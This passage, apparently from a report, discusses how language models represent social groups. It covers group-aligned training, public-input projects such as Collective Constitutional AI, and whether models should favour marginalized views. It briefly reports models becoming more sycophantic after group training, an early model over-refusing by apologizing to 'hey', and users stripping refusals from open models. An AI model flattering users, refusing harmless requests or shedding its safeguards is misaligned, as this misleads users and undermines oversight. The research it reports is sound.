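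Suppose two groups of equal size average 2.5 and 3.5 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. Group membership then explains 10% of the variation. If a model halves the gap between the averages, to 2.75 and 3.25, but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.2, membership explains 61%. The model has made members more typical of their group even though it has brought the group averages closer together.

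There is good evidence that variation within groups shrinks when models imitate people. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which imitations of particular people varied less than the people did on 154 of 164 measures. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found a similar loss of variation in all eight models it tested, and training them to play characters made it worse. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also found simulated members of a group too similar to one another, but notes that its prompts specified only a group identity, which may partly explain the similarity.

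The caricature also depends on the model. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.1 portrayed American partisans as hostile to the other party, while Gemini portrayed them as biased towards their own. Da Silva and colleagues cite earlier work that found models favouring different groups on different topics. A developer therefore can't fix the problem with one standard correction.

### Equal training, unequal results

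A developer could instead train a separate version of a model on each group's real answers. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, did this for 13 American groups defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They rewrote survey questions as chat messages and had a model write replies defending each possible answer. For each group, they then used DPO to train four small open models to prefer replies that defended the group's most common answer. Groups in the same category got the same questions and the same number of examples, so Democrats and Republicans each had 28,170 examples.

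The researchers tested the models on about 265 new questions. These figures show how often a model favoured the group's most common answer, averaged over the four models:

| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 53% |
| Republicans | 35% | 42% |
| Women | 39% | 48% |
| Men | 41% | 44% |

Every group gained, but the gap between the parties roughly doubled. Women went from slightly behind men to ahead of them, and people who had never married gained more than married people. Differences by education and income were too small to distinguish from chance. Adding a label to the prompt without any training barely helped.

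Training also changed how much the models flattered users, and the effect differed by group. The researchers took Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and measured how strongly a model affirmed the poster. Models trained on Republican answers affirmed posters less than before in all four cases, while those trained on Democratic answers affirmed them more in three of the four. The Democratic versions also gave up fewer correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?". The prompts named no political group.

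Some of this may not be flattery. One writer had left work for five hours because a grandmother was in hospital, then got into trouble over a lunch break. The Democratic version blamed the employer, while the Republican version defended workplace rules. The closest training question asked whether people had cut their working hours for their family, and the most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned an attitude to work.

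They also warn that "unequal gain is not, by itself, unfairness". The gains may differ because one group's answers were further from the original model's, or because its members agreed less with one another. A developer who wanted equal results might have to train the model more for Republicans than for Democrats, and some people would call that unequal treatment.

This method lets the largest faction inside a group speak for the whole group, as does training on each country's most popular survey answer. People who fit no category, such as those who lean towards neither party, get no model.

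### What do Muslim women think of the headscarf?

Suppose a user in Quebec asks a model this question. Suppose also that, of 100 Muslim women there, 45 consider the headscarf a religious duty, 35 consider it a choice that Islam leaves to them, and 20 would prefer that women didn't wear it. (The figures are invented.)

If these answers score 5, 3 and 1 for support, the average is 3.5, so a model might describe Muslim women as mildly in favour. That description fits almost none of the women who see it as a duty or dislike it. The most common answer is that it is a duty, but 55 of the 100 women don't believe that.

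A spokesperson might be a lawyer who wears a headscarf and campaigns against Bill 21. She can explain the law and answer follow-up questions, but she may say little about women whose relatives press them to cover, because her opponents would use it against her campaign. A television producer who supports the law could instead invite a woman who stopped wearing the headscarf and wants it kept out of schools. Both women would be sincere, and viewers would assume that whichever one was invited spoke for Muslim women.

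A model would probably answer as a woman who wears a headscarf and focus on discrimination, much as models imitating non-binary people focused on pronouns. This is a guess, since none of these experiments covered headscarves. A more detailed persona might not help much. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) finds that models use only one or two dimensions of a combined identity. When Wang, Shan and Ku replaced short invented profiles with longer ones, the errors grew.

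An account of the disagreement could read like this:

Muslim women disagree about the headscarf. Many believe Islam requires them to cover their hair, and others interpret the same texts differently. Some women who don't wear a headscarf still oppose laws against it, while others support limits for public officials. Circumstances matter too. Iran has punished women for uncovering their hair, and Quebec forbids public school teachers to wear a headscarf at work. I don't have a reliable survey of how common each view is in Quebec.

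This is the best of the four answers for someone who wants to know what Muslim women think. However, a politician could quote the disagreement as proof that the ban harms nobody. A group fighting a law may have good reason to present a single view in court, but a model answering a curious user isn't arguing the group's case.

Sometimes a user wants one voice, for example to practise for a debate. The model could then speak as a Montreal teacher who wears a headscarf as a religious duty and opposes Bill 21. This gives the user a definite position to argue with, without attributing it to every Muslim woman.

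### Is a poor imitation better than none?

A town council might have to approve a dress code for swimming pool staff by the next day, with no Muslim women in the room. A model's output could alert the council that the draft would force some women out of their jobs, which its members might not have considered. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that imitations may be justified in pilot studies, or where real participants would cost too much or have to read distressing material. They also found no sign that models' answers resembled those of outsiders in tasks such as rating toxic comments, where identity made little difference to the answers.

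Táíwò makes a similar concession about deference, which "may well be the best we can do" if nothing changes about who gets into the room, but thinks that who gets in is the last thing anyone should treat as fixed. A model that imitates a group for almost no cost could make it easier to keep excluding the group's members. A council that once invited local women to a meeting might decide it no longer needs to. According to Stanford University, Salkin lists "crowding out" among the usual arguments for representatives who resemble the people they represent, and a model could crowd out even an unrepresentative spokesperson.

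Whether the imitation is better than nothing also depends on how the council uses it. If the council asks the model for possible objections, a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes. If it asks what percentage of Muslim women would object, the model may confidently give a number that is badly wrong. Models that reverse the views of Catholics and atheists could leave the council worse informed than if it had not asked. The council could use the list of objections tonight, approve the dress code for a month, and ask the women who work at the pool before making it permanent.

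## Taking part without control over the decision

Suppose the council does ask the women who work at the pool. It could collect their ratings of several drafts, hold a meeting to hear their reasons, give them two of the twelve votes on the dress code, or promise not to adopt a code they reject. AI developers who want to include more people have mostly collected ratings or held meetings. Critics object that a developer learns more about a group this way but keeps the same power over it.

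### Sampled, consulted, given a vote or given a veto

Sampling collects people's answers as data. Consultation lets people give reasons and raise points the council had missed, but the council can ignore what they say. A vote counts even if the council disagrees with it, and a veto can block a decision.

More formal power doesn't always mean more influence. Two votes out of twelve change nothing if the other ten people agree with each other, while a good argument at a meeting might persuade all ten. If the pool already forbids headscarves, a veto over new dress codes doesn't help the women who wear them, because blocking a new code leaves the ban in place. Similarly, a group that could only veto changes to a language model couldn't change what the developer had already built.

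Peter and Devlin don't think full control is always the right goal, but they argue that inclusion run by those in power "does not – and cannot – dislodge this power", and may even add to it. They cite a warning about "participation-washing", in which a company gets cheap labour and a reputation for openness from people who have no real say. They also cite researchers who think public input on rules gives large companies some political legitimacy.

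"Cannot" is too strong, because information can also help people outside the company. A regulator or rival could use published ratings to show that a model serves some groups badly. Even so, someone else has to act on the information.

### Three projects

PRISM, STELA and Collective Constitutional AI are among the best-known attempts to widen whose views shape a model.

| Project | Who took part | What they did | What others decided |
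|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | About 1,500 English speakers | Talked with models and rated the answers | Whether to train a model on the ratings |
| STELA | 44 people in small community groups | Discussed how models should behave | How to merge their views into one set of rules |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 US adults | Proposed rules and voted on them | How to screen, merge and word the rules, and which to use in products |

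PRISM mainly sampled people, while STELA consulted them. According to Peter and Devlin, STELA seems to have paid its participants well and given them time to debate. STELA's researchers included two of the three people who wrote *Decolonial AI*. A larger project from 2025 is collecting the views of about 15,000 people in five countries on ten specific uses of AI. Peter and Devlin class all three projects as consultative because the participants could not determine how any finished model would behave.

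Collective Constitutional AI came closest to giving people a vote. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help write a "constitution", a list of written principles. An AI model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the developer trains on those judgments. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

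Anthropic's earlier account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, is unusually open about how much the organizers decided. They invited only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because participants in a pilot without this filter wrote off-topic statements. The filter excluded people who might be affected by AI but did not follow news about it. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. They cast 34 votes each on average, so a typical participant judged at most about an eighth of the remaining statements.

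The software found two groups of participants with different opinions. The organizers kept only statements that enough people in both groups supported, so each group had something close to a veto over the text. The organizers then removed duplicates, combined similar statements and reworded them for training. They conceded that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better.

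Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The one trained on the public's constitution showed less stereotyping in all nine categories of a standard test, though Anthropic called the difference small. The two were about equally helpful and had similar political leanings. Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models and thought this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. Early versions of the models apologized for being harmful when a user typed "hey", until staff gave the harmlessness data less weight. The public didn't vote on the prompts or on how to weight the data, so even a binding vote on the principles would have covered only part of the training.

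### What happened to the public's principles

Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic adopted only one publicly chosen principle in its later models. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, published in March 2024, confirms that it added one, which tells the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles dated from May 2023. The public's constitution and Anthropic's already shared about half of their ideas, so counting only the added principle slightly understates how much the public and the company agreed. But Anthropic still chose which of the public's new ideas to use.

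Anthropic reported asking outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on its January 2026 constitution, and mentioned no public vote. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) objects that the new constitution never mentions the 2023 experiment or incorporates any of its lessons.

The second complaint may go too far. Participants in 2023 wanted balanced information that reflected all sides. According to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026), the new constitution is meant to have Claude draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth, which is close to what they asked for. However, the participants could not restore this principle if Anthropic removed it.

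The same article describes conversations with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which Anthropic hopes "might inform" its work. One discussion, about how a mentor can act as an external conscience, led staff to give Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude then misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests. The outsiders' ideas clearly mattered, but the company decided which to try. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page also presents a study of nearly 81,000 Claude users, about eighty times the number who took part in 2023. The users described their hopes and fears but did not vote on any rules.

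Consultation can still be worthwhile. Anthropic argues that public input can reveal blind spots, and the disability principle seems to be an example. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) argues separately for publishing AI constitutions, because the public can then see what a company intends and hold it to account. Carlsmith helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking personally. Abiri replies that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it governs. Publication gives critics a text to quote against the company, but a user who dislikes the text can do little except complain, switch models or ask a legislature to step in.

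### When raters answer for the client

Participation can also fail earlier, if raters answer as they think the client would. Peter and Devlin trace this habit to poor working conditions, where raters who miss strict quality targets may have to work extra hours without pay.

Suppose a platform pays 10 cents for each rating that matches the client's answer and nothing for the others. A Muslim rater finds a comment about headscarves hateful but thinks there is an 80% chance that the client considers it harmless. An honest rating earns her 2 cents on average, while calling the comment harmless earns her 8. Hiring ten more Muslim raters on the same terms would make the pool look more diverse but might barely change the labels.

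The experiment by Ali and colleagues showed that this pressure doesn't erase every difference between raters. A developer could measure its effect by giving the same raters similar comments to rate with and without the risk of losing pay. A developer that wants raters only to apply its own rules shouldn't describe their ratings as the views of their communities.

Isolation makes it harder for raters to object. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes how Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, kept workers from sharing information about clients. Researchers built a site called Turkopticon that exposed clients who treated workers badly and helped workers push collectively for better jobs. The site gave workers some power over their working conditions, but not over what clients did with the labels. Developers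 may also deal with raters through an intermediary. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the platforms it works with are responsible for engaging and managing data workers.

### The right to stay out

Some communities would rather not supply data at all. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern how others collect, own and use data about them. Peter and Devlin mention a Māori community that created data representing itself and licensed it, which let the community decide who could use the data and on what terms. This gave it binding control over its data, but not over anyone else's model.

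Such refusals conflict with the aim of including everyone. A developer who measures how many groups a model represents will count a missing group as a fault to fix, even if the group chose to stay out. Staying out also has a drawback, because the model will still answer questions about Māori people but will rely on what outsiders have written. Not everyone in a community will agree with a refusal, either. A young Māori speaker might want a chatbot that works well in her language, and the people who refuse on her behalf may be the community's most advantaged members.

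The right to refuse seems strongest for things a community made or keeps, such as recordings of its elders. It is much weaker for facts that anyone may report, because otherwise a government could use it to suppress accounts of how it treats its minorities. A model could respect a refusal by not using the recordings and by sending users to the community's own service, if there is one, while still reporting public facts.

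### Moving control closer to the people affected

Peter and Devlin want to decentralize alignment, partly because they think, following Foucault, that whoever controls knowledge tends to gain power from it. They use two hypothetical cases to show that who should have control depends on what a model is for.

The first is a chatbot that helps voters compare political parties. Peter and Devlin worry that private companies, often American or Chinese, are taking over the role of informing citizens. They would have a public body or trusted third party run the chatbot, using only vetted documents to present a range of views. The uniformity that RLHF produces is useful here because voters should get consistent information. Parties, citizens and independent monitors would help design the system, but a central authority might have to settle disagreements. Peter and Devlin don't want each party to run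 its own model, since that could create echo chambers. Their plan depends heavily on the authority's independence. If a ruling party controlled the authority, it could influence what every voter heard, which might be worse than having several biased companies compete.

The second case is a video game whose characters talk freely with players. Each community would train its own portrayal with LoRA, the low-compute method Varshney proposed, and license it to game studios. Communities wouldn't need one another's agreement, and members who disliked their community's version could make another. Peter and Devlin warn against creating an elderly working-class character by adding an "elderly" correction to a "working class" one, because a studio could use this as an excuse to leave out elderly working-class people.

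A community that disliked a storyline could veto the use of its portrayal by withdrawing its licence. But the studio would still write the story, and another company would have trained the underlying model. Peter and Devlin also accept that studios may have to moderate what the characters say, since some communities advocate violence.

They have not tested either design. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, points out that people can at least retrain someone else's model. Internet users have removed the refusals from open models, and the American company Perplexity retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek to undo its censorship. But people with bad intentions can do the same, and reaching a large audience takes expensive infrastructure.

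### Keeping the argument open

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe would be suspicious of any final settlement, local or global. She argues that every political consensus excludes someone, and that calling it rational or neutral hides the exclusion. In her view, opponents in a healthy democracy accept each other's right to take part but keep fighting over what liberty and equality require.

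In the 2023 vote, one proposed statement was that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another was roughly the reverse. The organizers dropped both because the two opinion groups disagreed. But a model still has to act when the two values conflict, so the choice was left to whoever controlled the rest of the training. A developer influenced by Mouffe could publish the rejected statements, explain which of them the model follows in practice, and hold a new vote every year.

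LaCroix similarly argues from economics that alignment needs lasting institutions through which affected communities can contest and reshape decisions. But permanent contestation favours people who can afford to keep contesting. A company can pay staff to attend every meeting, while a cleaner at the pool may lose wages to attend one.

### Local majorities, legal liability and bargaining power

Local control can also give power to a local majority, as aligning a model with a country's average opinion does. A teacher in Quebec who wears a headscarf might prefer a distant company's rules to her own province's. Peter and Devlin acknowledge that people could use local values to justify oppression. Letting dissenters form their own subgroup helps only if they can afford to train a model and the decision doesn't bind everyone.

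Companies object on different grounds, because they remain legally responsible for what their systems do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. A company could reasonably refuse to let outsiders dictate answers that it may have to pay for. This justifies keeping control over answers that could break the law, but outsiders could still share control over the many lawful ones. Liability doesn't rule out sharing power. In large German companies, employees elect half of the supervisory board, and the company is still liable for its actions. But the shareholders' side usually has the deciding vote in a tie, so control is still not equal.

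Another option is for everyone affected to negotiate the standards a model must meet. But negotiated standards favour whoever can more easily walk away. In a standard model named after the mathematician John Nash,

each side's share = its fallback + half of (total value of a deal − both fallbacks)

Suppose a deal between a game studio and a community is worth 100. Without it, the studio could write the characters itself and get 50, while the community would get 10. The formula gives the studio 70 and the community 30. If another studio's offer raises the community's fallback to 30, the studio gets 60 and the community gets 40. A right to refuse therefore gives little bargaining power to a community whose portrayal the studio can cheaply imitate.

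## Whether a model should give priority to marginalized standpoints

A community with little bargaining power depends on what developers choose to do for it. Developers could, for instance, train a model to give priority to the views of marginalized groups. But "priority" can mean anything from mentioning a view to siding with it, and an argument for mentioning a view may not justify siding with it.

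### Five options and two questions

A developer deciding how a model should handle disputes has at least five options:

- equal presentation, in which the model gives each main position the same space and equally confident wording, and draws no conclusion
- guaranteed inclusion, in which it always reports what members of an affected marginalized group think, however few they are, without treating them as right
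- greater weight for relevant experience, in which it treats a group's judgment as stronger evidence on questions that the group's experience helps to answer
- a general preference for the less powerful side, whatever the question
- open disclosure, in which it tells the user what position it has taken and why

Disclosure can accompany any of the other options, and a model can include a group's view while giving every position equal space. Fazelpour and Fleisher distinguish excluding a view from attenuating it, which means reducing its influence. Guaranteed inclusion prevents exclusion, but a view can appear in an answer without affecting the conclusion. Of these options, only giving the view extra weight increases its influence.

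Suppose one user reports that a white manager told a Black engineer "You're so articulate" after a presentation, and asks whether this was racist. Another user asks whether the United States should pay reparations for slavery. A model might answer like this:

| Option | Was the remark racist? | Should the US pay reparations? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal presentation | Some people would take it as a compliment. Others would hear surprise that a Black engineer speaks well. | Supporters say the country owes a debt for slavery and later discrimination. Opponents say people alive today shouldn't have to pay it. |
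| Guaranteed inclusion | The same, plus: Many Black professionals say they often get this compliment and find it insulting. | The same, plus: Many descendants of enslaved people support payments, and some oppose them. |
| Greater weight for relevant experience | It probably was, whatever the manager intended. People who often hear this remark say it tends to express surprise. | Descendants' accounts are strong evidence of lasting harm. They don't settle who should pay, and people disagree about that. |
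| General preference | Yes, it was racist. | Yes, it should. |
| Open disclosure | It probably was. I gave most weight to Black professionals' accounts. Someone who cares more about intent may disagree. | I think it should, because I put repairing past wrongs first. Someone who puts individual responsibility first may disagree. |

Experience is more relevant to whether the remark was racist, which depends largely on how often white colleagues get the same compliment, and in what tone. An engineer who has heard it from ten managers, none of whom said it to white colleagues, has evidence that her own manager may lack. She still can't know what he was thinking, and her experience doesn't settle whether a remark has to be ill-intentioned to count as racist.

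On reparations, people who have experienced discrimination can describe what it has done to their families, but they can still misjudge what a payment scheme would cost. Whether to pay reparations also depends on how much of today's wealth gap comes from slavery and later discrimination, which economists and historians study, and on whether a debt passes to taxpayers whose ancestors arrived afterwards, which is a moral question. Precedents matter too, and anyone can look them up. For example, the United States paid $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American it had interned during the Second World War.

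### Better knowledge

The case from knowledge applies standpoint theory's advantage thesis to a model's answers:

1. Some disputed questions have more and less accurate answers.
2. People with relevant experience of oppression answer some of these questions more accurately than others do.
3. A model should give more weight to judgments that are more likely to be accurate.
4. On those questions, it should therefore give more weight to people with that experience.

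How much more weight depends on how much more accurate they are. Suppose people who often hear such remarks can tell an insult from a compliment 80% of the time, and other people can do so 60% of the time. Suppose also that the two are equally likely beforehand and that everyone judges independently. (The figures are invented.) If one experienced person calls the remark an insult and *n* others call it a compliment,

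odds that it is an insult = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.6)ⁿ

Against three others, the odds are about 1.2 to 1 in the experienced person's favor, although a majority vote would go the other way. Four others would outweigh the experienced person. If experience raised accuracy only to 65%, the experienced person would outweigh one other person but not two.

Nobody has measured these accuracies for racist remarks, but a study of ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, comes a little closer. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, had 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rate how ableist online comments were on a ten-point scale. One comment told an autistic person to "consider it a gift" because autism makes people smart. For 175 comments that the researchers had classed as ableist, disabled people's ratings averaged 7.15 and non-disabled people's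 6.19. For 25 other comments, both averages were about 2.2. Disabled people therefore distinguished the two sets more sharply, rather than seeing more prejudice in every comment.

However, the researchers found many of the 175 comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had complained of ableism, so disabled raters were likely from the start to agree with the classification.

The argument from knowledge supports giving a group's view more weight when the group has relevant experience. When nobody knows how accurate the group is, the argument still supports including its view, which may contain evidence that others lack. It doesn't support preferring the less powerful side in general, and it can also justify giving more weight to people who aren't marginalized. A researcher who has compared thousands of performance reviews of Black and white staff may know more about the word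 "articulate" than either the engineer or her manager. The argument gives no reason to expect special accuracy from a Black colleague who has never heard or discussed such remarks.

### Repair of past exclusion

Another ground for priority is that society owes something to groups it has wronged, whether or not they know more:

1. Institutions wrongly kept some groups from publishing, doing research and holding office.
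2. The writing and records that models learn from therefore still contain too little by these groups and too much prejudice about them.
3. Whoever profits from the results of a wrong has some duty to help repair it.
4. Developers profit from this writing and these records.
5. Developers should therefore do more for these groups than treat them equally from now on.

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, make a similar case about software that decides who gets jobs, loans or bail. They object that researchers on fairness in machine learning usually assume that society already rewards merit, and so try to cancel out differences between groups. A reparative system would instead direct resources to people whom society has deprived of them. Davis and colleagues don't require an identified wrongdoer and victim, as lawyers usually do before they speak of reparation, because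 much oppression works through institutions and habits, with no single culprit.

Davis and colleagues give the example of a recruitment program that Amazon began developing in 2014. The company left out applicants' gender, but the program learned from ten years of mostly male hiring and gave lower scores to graduates of women's colleges. Davis and colleagues would use gender openly, raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and perhaps lower scores that reflect stereotypes of white masculinity. If that proved unworkable, they would keep machine learning out of hiring.

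Their other main example, COMPAS, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS overestimated the risk for Black defendants more often than for white ones. The company behind it replied that a high score meant the same risk for both groups. Both can be true. Suppose that, in each group, 60% of the people flagged as high risk reoffend, as do 20% of the rest. If the program flags 50 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white ones, it wrongly flags 20 of the 60 Black defendants who don't reoffend (33%), but only 8 of the 72 white defendants who don't (11%). Davis and colleagues suggest a higher threshold for calling a Black defendant high risk, partly because heavy policing of poor Black neighbourhoods distorts the records.

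They expect resistance from people who think society is already fair, and they acknowledge that laws often forbid using race or gender in such decisions. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, supports a reparative approach to housing algorithms but notes that philosophers disagree about what reparations are. Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, develop the proposal at book length and replace fairness with repair as the aim.

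This is harder to apply to chatbots, because answers aren't scarce in the way jobs are. Giving a job to someone whom past hiring would have excluded transfers something valuable to that person. If a model labels a remark racist on weak evidence, the engineer gains nothing comparable, and she may lose a complaint she filed on the model's advice.

The argument from repair therefore best supports guaranteed inclusion. It also gives developers a reason to fund work that fills the gaps exclusion left in the record, such as new archives and translations, if the communities agree. It doesn't support taking a group's side on every question, since people who were wrongly silenced can still be mistaken.

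### A counterweight to bias elsewhere

Some people would have a model lean one way because so much else leans the other:

1. Newspapers, schools and search results tend to favour dominant groups' views.
2. What matters for a user's judgment is the balance of everything the user reads.
3. A model that leans towards marginalized groups brings that balance closer to even.
4. Models should therefore lean that way.

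The third premise holds only for some users. Suppose half of what a user reads about reparations comes from a model, and 80% of the rest opposes reparations. If the model's answers are evenly divided, 65% of everything the user reads on the subject is opposed. To balance the total, 80% of the model's answers would have to favour reparations. Now suppose a second user also gets half their reading from the model, but the rest is 80% in favour. The same tilt would leave this user's total at 80% in favour, while evenly divided answers would bring it down to 65%. To balance everyone's reading, a developer would have to find out what each person reads, which would be a serious intrusion.

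The developer must also know which way the model already leans. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, even Grok, whose usual answers were the most evenly liked overall, leaned towards the liberal side on affirmative action and the conservative side on deportation. The liberal side isn't always the less powerful one, but a developer who added a tilt without measuring first could increase an existing one.

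If the bias is inside the model, the developer can correct it directly. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) proposes a measure of whether models endorse human rights equally for all identities. It counts an answer as hedging if the answer affirms a right while also undermining it. If a model hedged more about the rights of Roma people than about those of Swedes, the remedy would be to make it hedge equally little about both. Because that remedy is equal treatment, this part of the case for a counterweight supports impartiality.

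### Equity Bias

Lockwood defends deliberate bias in a 2026 proposal called "Equity Bias". The proposal is for "more bias from multiple perspectives", which is milder than the tilt towards marginalized groups that its name suggests. Following the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, Lockwood holds that all interpretation begins from prior assumptions, so no system can be free of bias. Lockwood also argues that some biases are good, such as the one against human trafficking.

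The proposal has three stages. Developers first investigate whose knowledge a system contains and whose is missing. They then design the system with the people it affects and decide with them what counts as success. After release, they keep comparing the system's results with what happens and let the people affected challenge the system.

For example, programs that forecast dengue outbreaks usually rely on official data, though social media often give earlier warnings. Lockwood proposes adding such informal sources and having health workers and community organizations help separate real signals from rumours. The argument from knowledge is persuasive here because the eventual number of cases shows whether the added sources helped, but no later count can show whether a model gave the right amount of space to supporters of reparations.

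Lockwood's proposal mostly supports guaranteed inclusion and open disclosure, but it is less clear about control. Lockwood writes that inclusion doesn't require handing over full decision-making power, since patients shouldn't choose one another's operations, but also suggests a standing community board that could trigger a redesign. Lockwood concedes that some perspectives are more relevant than others, that companies could adopt the method for show, and that some conflicts may be impossible to resolve. A developer would also still have to choose which biases to add and how much each should count, because adding more makes a system more balanced only if they don't all point the same way.

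### The case for impartial presentation

People often consult a model to make up their own minds, and if it quietly gives one side the better arguments, it makes part of the decision for them. Defenders of priority can reply that equal presentation also steers people, since someone has to decide what the sides are. Persuasion isn't always a fault, either. Stray and colleagues point out that a model that never changed anyone's mind would have to leave out the facts most likely to do so. Defenders can also reply that open disclosure lets users discount a tilt. But disclosure helps only people who read it, and someone who reads that a model favours reparations still doesn't know which opposing arguments it left out.

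Developers also lack a mandate. Voters can remove a parliament that adopts reparations, but they can't remove the staff who train a chatbot. The reply is that nobody voted for equal presentation either. When Anthropic asked members of the American public for principles in 2023, the statement that AI "should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) got too little support to enter the public's constitution. That is slight evidence against a ban on such principles, but it doesn't show that the public wants them used. The lack of a mandate counts most against a general preference for marginalized standpoints, which would have a company take sides on laws that voters are still debating. A company needs much less authority to report what an affected group thinks.

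People also disagree about who is marginalized. If a white cleaner calls a Black executive articulate, a model that generally favors marginalized standpoints has to decide whether race or rank matters more. The usual reply is that many cases are clear, which is true but doesn't help with the others. Giving greater weight to relevant experience avoids some of the difficulty, because the developer can ask who has often received such remarks instead of ranking everyone by power. The cleaner may know more than the executive about how managers talk to cleaners, but less about how people praise Black professionals.

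If a model is allowed to favour some groups, whoever controls it next may also use that permission to favour different ones. A new owner might believe that native-born Christians are the truly marginalized group, keep the rule and change the list of favoured groups. Defenders of priority can reply that such an owner would bias the model anyway. But employees and users could object more easily if the company had promised equal presentation, because the change would break a promise instead of reinterpreting one. Here too a narrow rule is safer than a broad one, because the owner would have to show what relevant experience a group has, and on which questions, instead of only declaring the group weak.

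### Paternalism, trust and what users prefer

Giving priority to marginalized standpoints can be patronizing. A model that always took the side of Black Americans would have to treat one view as theirs, such as support for reparations, and would misrepresent those who disagree. It might also imply that Black Americans couldn't win an argument without help. Defenders can reply that ignoring people is no more respectful, and that a developer can ask them what they want.

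Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, showed 106 disabled people two sets of notes on ableism in short stories. One set drew on other disabled people's comments and used blunt terms such as "infantilization". GPT-4o wrote the other, using cautious phrases such as "may reinforce stereotypes". Participants believed that an AI had produced both. They agreed with each set about 72% of the time, but when asked to choose, 44% preferred GPT-4o's notes, 23% preferred the other set and the rest had no preference.

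Participants may not have preferred GPT-4o's notes because of their cautious tone. The notes were also shorter and easier to skim, while the other set merged several people's comments and sometimes proposed corrections that didn't match its explanations. Both sets assumed that the stories were ableist, so neither was impartial. Still, the experiment suggests that people don't automatically prefer the more forceful defence of their own group. Some participants disliked the whole exercise, and one wrote that enforcing acceptable language treats disabled people "as victims that need saving".

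Cautious wording can also annoy people. When Phutane and colleagues asked 40 disabled people to assess explanations by AI models from 2024, some objected to Llama's phrase "not ableist, but potentially condescending" because they considered such condescension ableist. Participants also found some of the harsher explanations judgmental. Gemini labeled a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious", while one participant thought people who say such things may not realize that some wheelchair users will always need a wheelchair.

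Emphasis on identity can also put people off. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) reports interviews with people who had tried two companion chatbots with an assigned race. Nearly all preferred the one instructed not to mention race. This was a small study of how chatbots present themselves, so it provides little evidence about which views they should favour.

The most practical reason for impartiality is to keep users' trust, since a model can't inform people who have stopped using it. Stray and colleagues found that participants strongly disliked (an average rating of 0.25 or less out of 1) 14% of one-sided answers but only 4% of balanced ones. One person complained that an answer in favour of diversity programmes "targeted women and not other people". But some readers of balanced answers complained of false balance.

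These results concern answers that argue for one side throughout, which is more extreme than including a group's view or giving it extra weight on one point. They also don't show whether marginalized users trust balanced answers as much as others do. A better test would keep the answers' length and format the same and change only how much weight the group's experience gets and whether the model discloses that weighting. It would also include raters from inside and outside the group.

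Until someone runs that test, the disabled participants' complaints offer some guidance on wording. The participants wanted a definite answer with specific reasons and no guesses about anyone's motives. A model answering the engineer might explain that this compliment often expresses surprise at a Black person's fluency, and why that is insulting even from someone friendly. It might add that her manager may not have known this.
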